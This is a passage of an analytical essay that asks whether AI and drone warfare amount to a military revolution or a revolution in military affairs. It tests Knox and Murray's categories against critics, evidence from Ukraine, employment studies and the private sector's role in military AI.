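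In the 2021 paper, Murray describes the atomic bombs of 1945 as only the "most obvious harbingers" of the fifth revolution, alongside radar, codebreaking and the first computers. He still gives the nuclear rivalry a large part in what followed. The missile race created demand for ever smaller microprocessors, and the US National Security Agency paid IBM and other firms to build machines that could attack Soviet ciphers.

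The Gulf War of 1991 then becomes one RMA, made up of precision weapons, stealth and satellite navigation, within an unfinished change that has affected the whole of society. Murray thought that Americans had mistaken this one RMA for the larger change. They put too much faith in technology after 1991 and forgot that "the enemy gets a vote", as they found in Iraq and Afghanistan. He regarded any military or technical lead as a "wasting asset". Jones reports a similar warning in *The Dark Path*, that rival powers now use the computing, precision and surveillance that Western dominance had rested on.

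Science and computing fit the definition of a military revolution better than missiles do, since they have changed civilian life and no general staff has directed them. But Murray's revision makes the categories less precise. He writes that some of the RMAs since 1945 took place outside the military, whereas he and Knox had defined an RMA as something armed forces do. And a revolution that covers eighty years of science and computing can include almost any new invention, even artificial intelligence, so assigning an invention to it doesn't show how much that invention matters.

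### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest item on the 2001 list to classify, because a government built them on purpose and military revolutions are supposed to happen without anyone directing them. Gray (2006), in *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, a study for the US Army War College, accepts the distinction and repeats the 2001 list, with nuclear weapons among the military revolutions, but two pages later he refers to "the nuclear RMA".

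Even if governments controlled the invention of nuclear weapons but not its consequences, this does not distinguish nuclear weapons from RMAs, which can also have consequences their creators did not intend. For example, the Prussian general staff did not intend its rivals to copy its methods.

A better argument for counting nuclear weapons as a military revolution is that they changed the framework of war. Murray believed they had prevented a third world war. They fit less clearly with the other half of the definition, which concerns society, because they required little of most people beyond taxes, unlike the French mass levy. Mitchell, who writes on military networks, adds that many people after 1945 thought nuclear weapons had revolutionized war, but that their role in war has been latent.

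Murray's revision deals with the social half of this problem by treating the bomb as part of a larger change. It does not remove the objection about direction, because governments also paid for much of the early work on computers. But that objection would rule out the French Revolution too, since the mass levy was a law that a committee pushed through. Every military revolution includes deliberate decisions, so the test only makes sense if it applies to the whole change, and nobody planned the whole of the French Revolution or the computer age.

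### Two terms and no agreed measure

The distinction has also proved hard to keep clear. Sullivan, an expert reviewer who admired the 2001 book, wrote that its eight historical chapters were about "military revolutions", though at least three of them are about RMAs. He then defined a military revolution as "a reshaping of military institutions to solve strategic and political challenges", which is close to what Knox and Murray mean by an RMA. The editors are partly to blame, because they used "military revolution" in the title of a book that is largely about RMAs.

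Rich Ganske argued in The Strategy Bridge that this sort of confusion is "not simply semantic", because anyone who mistakes an RMA for a military revolution will expect new weapons to settle questions of politics and strategy. Gray gave a different reason for keeping the terms apart. States choose to pursue an RMA, but a military revolution "forecloses on choice", and governments have to cope with it. Fifteen years before Murray's paper, he suggested adding the Information Revolution to the list, and he believed that the Pentagon's "transformation" programme of the 2000s was a response to a military revolution. If so, the US government could debate the details of the programme but could not choose to stay out of the revolution.

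The boundaries between the revolutions are harder to defend. Krepinevich, in The National Interest, wrote that changes build up until the character of conflict suddenly alters, as water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit. Historians have no comparable way to measure when that happens, and Gray quotes Black's 1995 remark that "there are no agreed-upon criteria" for measuring military change. John Morris, in his Modern War Institute article, accepts all five revolutions on the 2001 list but groups them into two eras, the first three and the last two.

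Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but most still find the term useful. Disagreement about the dates of military revolutions likewise does not show that nothing happened, but it does make the number of revolutions on a list weak evidence for anything, including how soon to expect another.

### Gray, Biddle and Black

Of these three sceptics, only Gray discusses Knox and Murray by name in the works covered here, and he disagrees with them least. He prefers to define an RMA simply as "a radical change in the character or conduct of war", because every added detail gives critics something to attack. He complains that defence officials forgot that theorists had invented the concept and began to expect benefits from it as if it were a machine. He also thinks the long debate distracted Americans from asking what their forces were for.

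Gray had doubted the RMA since 1996, before the book appeared. Wirtz (2025) reviews these early doubts in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*. Gray expected enemies to adapt, the technology to spread quickly because much of it was commercial, and forces that relied on information to suffer when they lost it. Wirtz thinks Gray was right in many ways, but notes that his points were familiar from military history. Knox and Murray could accept nearly all of them. Their list is harder to reconcile with Gray's finding from 2006 that a revolution in social attitudes to war may matter more than one in warfare. Western reluctance to accept casualties is a social change that affects how states can use force, and none of Murray's lists include it.

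In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, bases his argument on loss rates and does not mention Knox and Murray. Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their initial tanks in the first year and a half of the war, but some earlier loss rates were higher. In 1943 Germany lost 113 percent of the tanks it had at the start of the year, and at Amiens in 1918 the British lost 98 percent of theirs in four days. Biddle estimates that Ukrainian artillery, with drones to find its targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He says the rise was modest because soldiers adapted by spreading out, taking cover and jamming guidance signals.

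The artillery figures are rough because they depend on Ukraine's official count of Russian casualties and on the assumption that artillery caused 85 percent of them. Eight is also well over twice three. The article dates from 2023, and Wirtz cites a 2024 claim by Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that drones had destroyed two-thirds of the Russian tanks lost in the war. Biddle's general point about adaptation still holds, since much of the history of drone warfare has consisted of countermeasures.

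In his book *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argues at length that the outcome of battles depends on how armies use their weapons, above all on what he calls the "modern system" of cover, dispersion and coordinated fire and movement, which armies had worked out by 1918. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, describes how Biddle tested his theory against a German breakthrough in 1918, a failed British attack in 1944 and the Gulf War, and then with statistics and computer simulations. In each test, his theory did better than explanations based on numbers or technology.

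Biddle's results fit Knox and Murray's book better than one might expect, because Bailey's chapter also dates the start of modern battle to 1917–18 and treats later changes as refinements. His results do challenge the claim that later RMAs were revolutionary, but Murray had already admitted that this was debatable. Casualty rates cannot settle whether a society is going through a military revolution.

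Black rejects the vocabulary of revolutions altogether, though neither *The RMA Examined* (Black 2006) nor his later essays single out Knox and Murray's distinction. He thinks writers on revolutions start from what forces can do, when they should start from the tasks governments set for those forces. In 1936–37 Britain might have needed tanks to fight Germany, or ships to fight Italy and Japan, and it already had troops fighting in Palestine and on the north-west frontier of India. No single RMA would have met all these needs. He also explains why people wanted to believe in one. After 1918, aircraft and tanks seemed to offer a way to avoid another war of attrition, and in the 1990s precision weapons seemed to offer victory without the heavy losses that Western publics would not accept.

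Most of this counts against the Pentagon's RMA, which Knox and Murray had criticized themselves. Black's later attack applies more to their own work, although its targets are Roberts and Parker. Black (2020), in *Military History*, objects to histories in which the West sets the path and other societies follow or fail. He asks where North Vietnam and the Taliban fit, and points out that South American forces have rarely fought other states since 1936, so a theory built on wars between states leaves out much of what armies do. Murray is open to this charge because he presented his five revolutions as an explanation of the rise of the West. His best defence is that they explain how much power a state can generate, not who wins a given war. They still explain little about armies whose main enemy is at home.

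### Recognizing a revolution from inside it

Hindsight is a problem for both categories. Gray argues that only the "audit of war" can confirm an RMA, and that even a victory may mislead. The German infantry tactics of March 1918 looked better than they were because the British defence was incompetent and the morning was foggy. A definition risks being circular if a new method counts as an RMA only when it wins. Krepinevich's definition, unlike Knox and Murray's, has this weakness because it requires a dramatic increase in effectiveness.

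Observers sometimes see an RMA coming. Soviet officers did in the 1980s, while Murray notes that most of the American military was surprised in 1991. He is much more pessimistic about foreseeing military revolutions. He writes that nobody recognized the first one until the modern state and its army had appeared by 1700, and that the people who made the later ones were mostly busy with immediate problems.

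Yet he was sure that the world was in the middle of the fifth. This is not quite a contradiction, because one can notice that society is changing quickly without knowing where the change will lead, which he refused to predict. But his own record is a reason for caution. Black observed in 2006 that the past looks different with distance, and that a new view of history might need a new set of revolutions. In 2001, with more than fifty years of hindsight, Murray and Knox chose nuclear weapons and missiles as the revolution of the period since 1945, but twenty years later Murray chose science and computing for the same decades.

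## Whether AI is a military revolution or an RMA: the debate up to 2026

Many people who write about AI and war call AI a revolution, but few separate military revolutions from RMAs. Three army officers have applied Knox and Murray's distinction to AI or to the wider changes around it, but none says outright that AI is a military revolution.

### Three officers who use both categories

Stephen Bates (2017), an Australian major, addressed the question in *Artificial Intelligence*, his master's thesis at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. He distinguished narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, which would match people at every kind of task and did not yet exist. He thought an RMA needed new technology, uses across many weapon systems, new ideas about fighting and a willingness to reorganize. Narrow AI met the first two conditions but not the last two, because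 armed forces mostly wanted automation to keep their own soldiers out of danger, and US policy required human control of weapons. He concluded that AI was so far neither an RMA nor a military revolution. He thought general AI might become a military revolution, but considered its effects unknowable.

Bates put his ingredients into a formula and wrote that the larger the result, the more an RMA looks like a military revolution. But Knox and Murray treat the two as different in kind, so even a huge change is still an RMA if it stays inside the armed forces. Bates's distinction between narrow and general AI also fits current systems poorly. Commercial language models in 2026 do many unrelated kinds of work, so they are not narrow in his sense, but they don't yet match people at everything.

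In an essay for the Modern War Institute, written in 2024 or later, John Morris leaves open whether recent changes amount to another RMA, a military revolution or a new paradigm of war. He thinks the answer may become clear in the next few years. AI is only a small part of his case. Most of his evidence is political: the ambitions of Russia and China, private military companies, and billionaires who rival states in influence. This focus on politics is closer to Knox and Murray's thinking than a focus on weapons would be.

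In *Signals of a New Revolution*, published by Global Security Review, Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, applies the distinction to the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to sort drone video with software. It now merges intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. Fecteau thinks it signals an RMA but may not yet be one. He counts the Pentagon's new AI offices as organizational change, but they are weak evidence of an RMA, because the Prussian and German RMAs changed how the army built and trained its fighting units. He gives no figures for the system's results in combat.

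### AI as an unfinished RMA

Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reached nearly the same result as Bates using a definition taken from Andrew Marshall. In *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*, Daniels (2022) examined the definition's four components in the United States and China. Technology and military systems were changing, but ways of operating and organization hardly were. American plans still centred on long-range fire and manoeuvre, with AI as an addition, and neither country had reorganized its forces around AI. He suggested watching for dependable ways to test AI at scale and for doctrine that changes how forces train.

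In his longer paper, *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels thought AI was more likely in the near term to complete the reconnaissance-strike RMA than to start a new one. Soviet theorists had described this RMA, which pairs sensors with precise weapons.

An article in the Australian Army's journal, *How Will Emerging Technological Revolutions Including Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Autonomous Systems...*, agrees that no RMA has happened yet. It treats AI and robotics as the only emerging technologies with revolutionary potential, but finds that in Ukraine and Israel they have improved existing equipment without making it obsolete. It uses the term RMA loosely, listing the Industrial Revolution among past examples. Obsolescence is also too strict a test, because the German campaign of 1940 did not make infantry or artillery obsolete either.

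### The comparison with electricity

Michael Horowitz (2018), a political scientist who later served in the Pentagon, called AI "the ultimate enabler" in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He thought it should be compared with electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than with a weapon such as a missile or a tank. He does not use Knox and Murray's categories, but his comparison is relevant to them because electricity changed factories and homes as well as armies, and no general staff directed it.

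Horowitz argued that the military effect of such a technology depends on how organizations use it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a floating airfield. He was unsure who would gain from AI. It would spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces if the useful versions came from commercial companies, but the richest states would pull further ahead if those versions needed secret military research or very expensive computing.

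In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) doubt that the laggards would catch up even in the first case. They propose a separate category, the "general-purpose military transformation", for the changes that technologies like electricity bring to war. Such a transformation affects almost every branch of the armed forces and works partly by making civilian industry more productive. It also takes decades. The British fleet had wireless telegraphy in 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

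Ding and Dafoe's main evidence is a comparison between Britain and Russia. Before 1914 the Russian military trained electrical scientists, tested equipment and made good electric mines, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled people. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had twenty-five telephones. The Germans could follow Russian messages and marching orders, and they took about 100,000 prisoners. To check whether Russia was simply backward at everything, Ding and Dafoe also compare submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists. There Russia came much closer to Britain. They admit that one case cannot prove a general theory.

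Their category resembles a military revolution in two ways: an army cannot carry it out alone, and a state that falls behind cannot easily catch up by spending money. But it does not require any change in politics or in what citizens owe the state. The prediction of slow change is the part most likely to fail for AI, because copying software costs far less than building a power station.

### Lindsay and King on what military AI needs

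Jon Lindsay doubts that AI's commercial success will carry over to combat. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he points out that companies have plenty of data, many chances to practise, and courts that enforce the rules, whereas war is rare, confusing and lawless. He expects armed forces that adopt AI to become more bureaucratic to support it, and to use it mostly in orderly settings away from the worst of the fighting. The war in Ukraine somewhat weakens his point about data, because years of daily drone flights must have produced a great deal of it.

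Lindsay, though sceptical about military AI, also suggests that the global economy that produced AI may be changing what people fight over and how. Trade and shared networks give states more ways to spy on one another and manipulate one another's societies, so conflict can move away from battlefields. In Knox and Murray's terms, this is a claim about the framework of war, which makes it one of the better reasons to take the idea of a military revolution seriously.

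Anthony King, a professor of war studies at Exeter, argues in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) that AI helps commanders but does not replace their judgement. According to the review in StrategyPage, he thinks AI has made war slower. Sensors and software expose even small units that try to move, so each side must first destroy the other's surveillance, and the fighting at Bakhmut in 2022–23 came to resemble Verdun. This is a good argument against expecting quick victories from AI, but it does not rule out an RMA, because Bailey dates the birth of modern battle to the equally grinding war of 1917–18.

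King's other main argument is that the armed forces can't develop AI software without Silicon Valley. According to Javed's review for Australian Outlook, King describes soldiers, engineers and company staff developing it together in Project Maven, Ukraine's Delta system and Israel's targeting programs. King thinks Silicon Valley's leading entrepreneurs now take part in strategy.

### Drones and software in Ukraine

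The boldest claims about Ukraine come from people with something to sell or a reform to promote. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calls the war one of the largest RMAs in history. As The Insider's *General AI* (2026) notes, he has since founded Perennial Autonomy, a company prominent in AI-enabled drones at the Ukrainian front.

Salinas and LeVay (2025), in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones*, call first-person view drones a "military revolution". They compare them with the arquebus, an early gun that became formidable once Spanish commanders combined it with pikes in a new formation, the tercio. They propose a nine-man drone squad in every infantry platoon. They suggest that drones might one day need a different defence economy, but nearly everything else in the article is about weapons, formations and doctrine, and Knox and Murray would call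 changes of that kind an RMA.

The figures for drones are striking but rough. Salinas and LeVay write in one place that drones cause 60 to 70 percent of casualties in Ukraine, and in another that they account for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems, which is a different measure. Greenwood, in *What Military Revolution?*, cites a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted drones failed to reach their targets in 2024.

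These numbers are compatible because the drones are cheap. Wirtz quotes Milley and Schmidt's estimate that a simple drone can cost $500 and that ten of them can immobilize a $10 million tank. At that price, even if four drones in five miss, it costs about $2,500 to get one to its target. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that the change lies in the use of cheap drones in large numbers, which undermines the old principle of concentrating one's forces.

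Thomas Greenwood, a retired Marine colonel, thinks the drones are evolutionary because neither side has broken through the other's defences. He uses Krepinevich's definition, which requires a large advantage over an opponent. When two armies adopt the same methods within months of each other, neither gains that advantage, however much the fighting changes. Greenwood also counts the French mass levy of 1793 as an RMA, though Knox and Murray use it as their model of a military revolution.

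Drone warfare in Ukraine is probably an RMA, since it comes close to meeting Knox and Murray's definition. Infantry squads now fly their own reconnaissance and strike missions, soldiers on both sides have changed how they move and hide, and the war has forced armies elsewhere to rethink the platoon. A rival can catch up by building factories, training troops and improving its jamming, as Russia has done, without changing its society.

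The case for AI is weaker than the case for drones. A human pilot steers most of the small drones behind these figures. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from many sources into a shared picture of the battlefield, and reviewers of King's book accept that such software speeds up targeting. But the published claims about it include nothing comparable to the loss figures for drones. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports that this official, who is responsible for the program, expects the side with more data, and a better understanding of it, to gain the advantage.

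Many specialists still avoid the word "revolution". In October 2026, Horowitz, Stacie Pettyjohn and Benjamin Jensen discussed whether an RMA is under way and whether it matters on the War on the Rocks podcast *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*. A year earlier, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz had said that war was "increasingly different" but that he did not love the word "revolutionary". Pettyjohn had titled her 2024 report on drones in Ukraine *Evolution Not Revolution*. In *Развитие ИИ может способствовать широкому применению ядерного оружия* (October 2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant similarly described AI and drones as part of a large-scale transformation of war.

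### Work, the economy and the state

To be a military revolution, AI would have to have effects outside the armed forces. Employment studies from 2026 find some effects on young workers but disagree about their size. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little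 exposure to AI.

None of this compares with the move from farms to factories, but that may be because AI is still at an early stage. Ding and Dafoe note that American electrification took off only in the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more from rebuilding the whole plant so that each machine had its own motor.

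Programmers may be at the earlier stage now. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Parts of the work that have not changed apparently limit how much of the extra code leads to releases.

There is even less evidence that AI has changed the state. The revolutions on Murray's lists changed what governments could take from their people, first in taxes and then in soldiers. AI has done nothing similar so far. Bates saw how it might when he wrote that people have always been a nation's primary resource and that machines could replace them. A government that could fight and produce weapons with far fewer soldiers and workers would depend less on its citizens' consent, which would reverse much of what began in 1793. Nothing in the employment figures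 or in Ukraine, where both armies still need large numbers of infantry, suggests that any country is near that point.

### Who directs military AI

AI most resembles a military revolution in that armed forces have limited control over it. They paid for much of the early work on computers but later came to rely on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir, as Freedman (2026) explains in *AI, Automation, and War*, his review of King. Kruck, a political scientist in Munich, finds that even the United States has struggled to control military innovation led by private experts, despite trying several approaches. In January, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, described Pentagon plans to put commercial language models, including Grok, on its classified networks, which means the Pentagon is adapting products that others designed.

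Cryptography gives a sharper example. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each AI company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

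Governments used to direct codebreaking, even when they paid companies such as IBM to build the machines. In this case, as far as is publicly known, two companies developed an important security capability first and then informed the state.

This is good evidence that armed forces don't direct AI. It is weaker evidence of a military revolution, because armed forces don't direct most civilian technology either, and the companies went to the government voluntarily. To count as a military revolution, a change has to escape military control and also recast the state or society, and AI has clearly done only the first.

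### An RMA within the fifth revolution

Murray's later list allows a third answer. If the fifth revolution is science and computing since the 1940s, then the wider social change has been going on for eighty years, and drones and targeting software are one more RMA within it, as precision weapons were in 1991. Wirtz takes a similar view without using Murray's list. He regards drones as the next phase of the information-based RMA that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s, and he expects some later technology to overshadow them in turn. Daniels's forecast that AI would complete the reconnaissance-strike RMA is consistent with this view.

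This answer fits the evidence of 2026 better than either of the simpler ones. It explains why the military changes are easy to see while the social ones are diffuse, and why companies are ahead of armies. But it is as vague as the revised list, because someone who had already accepted it could keep calling AI an RMA long after AI had changed the state as deeply as the French Revolution did.

### What each answer means for planning

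If AI is an RMA, most of the work falls to the armed forces, which need new concepts, units and training before a war. In a RAND Corporation report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) look at how AI could affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against dispersed command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. They suggest that US forces might have to change important parts of how they operate.

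Militaries that model themselves on one war risk being unprepared for a different kind. Greenwood notes that the US Air Force concentrated on nuclear bombing after 1945 and then lacked the skills it needed in Korea. He also cites Lawrence Freedman's warning that drone tactics from Ukraine's static front may not suit a war of movement.

If AI is a military revolution, a defence ministry can't prepare for it alone. Ding and Dafoe's argument implies that governments should spend money on technical education, electricity supply and a broad civilian industry. Russia had skilled mine-makers, but they could not make up for its lack of such an industry. Governments would also have to decide how far they can depend on a few companies, and how to support people whose jobs disappear. Because they could not know where the change was going, they would do better to keep several options open than to commit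 to one forecast.

Under the third answer, both kinds of preparation are necessary, but on different schedules. Drone units and jamming equipment need changing every few months, while schools and power grids take decades to change. Some of the civilian work is already urgent. After their discovery, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the newer cryptographic standards to the first half of 2027. Banks, hospitals and power companies that still use the affected algorithms will have to make the same switch.
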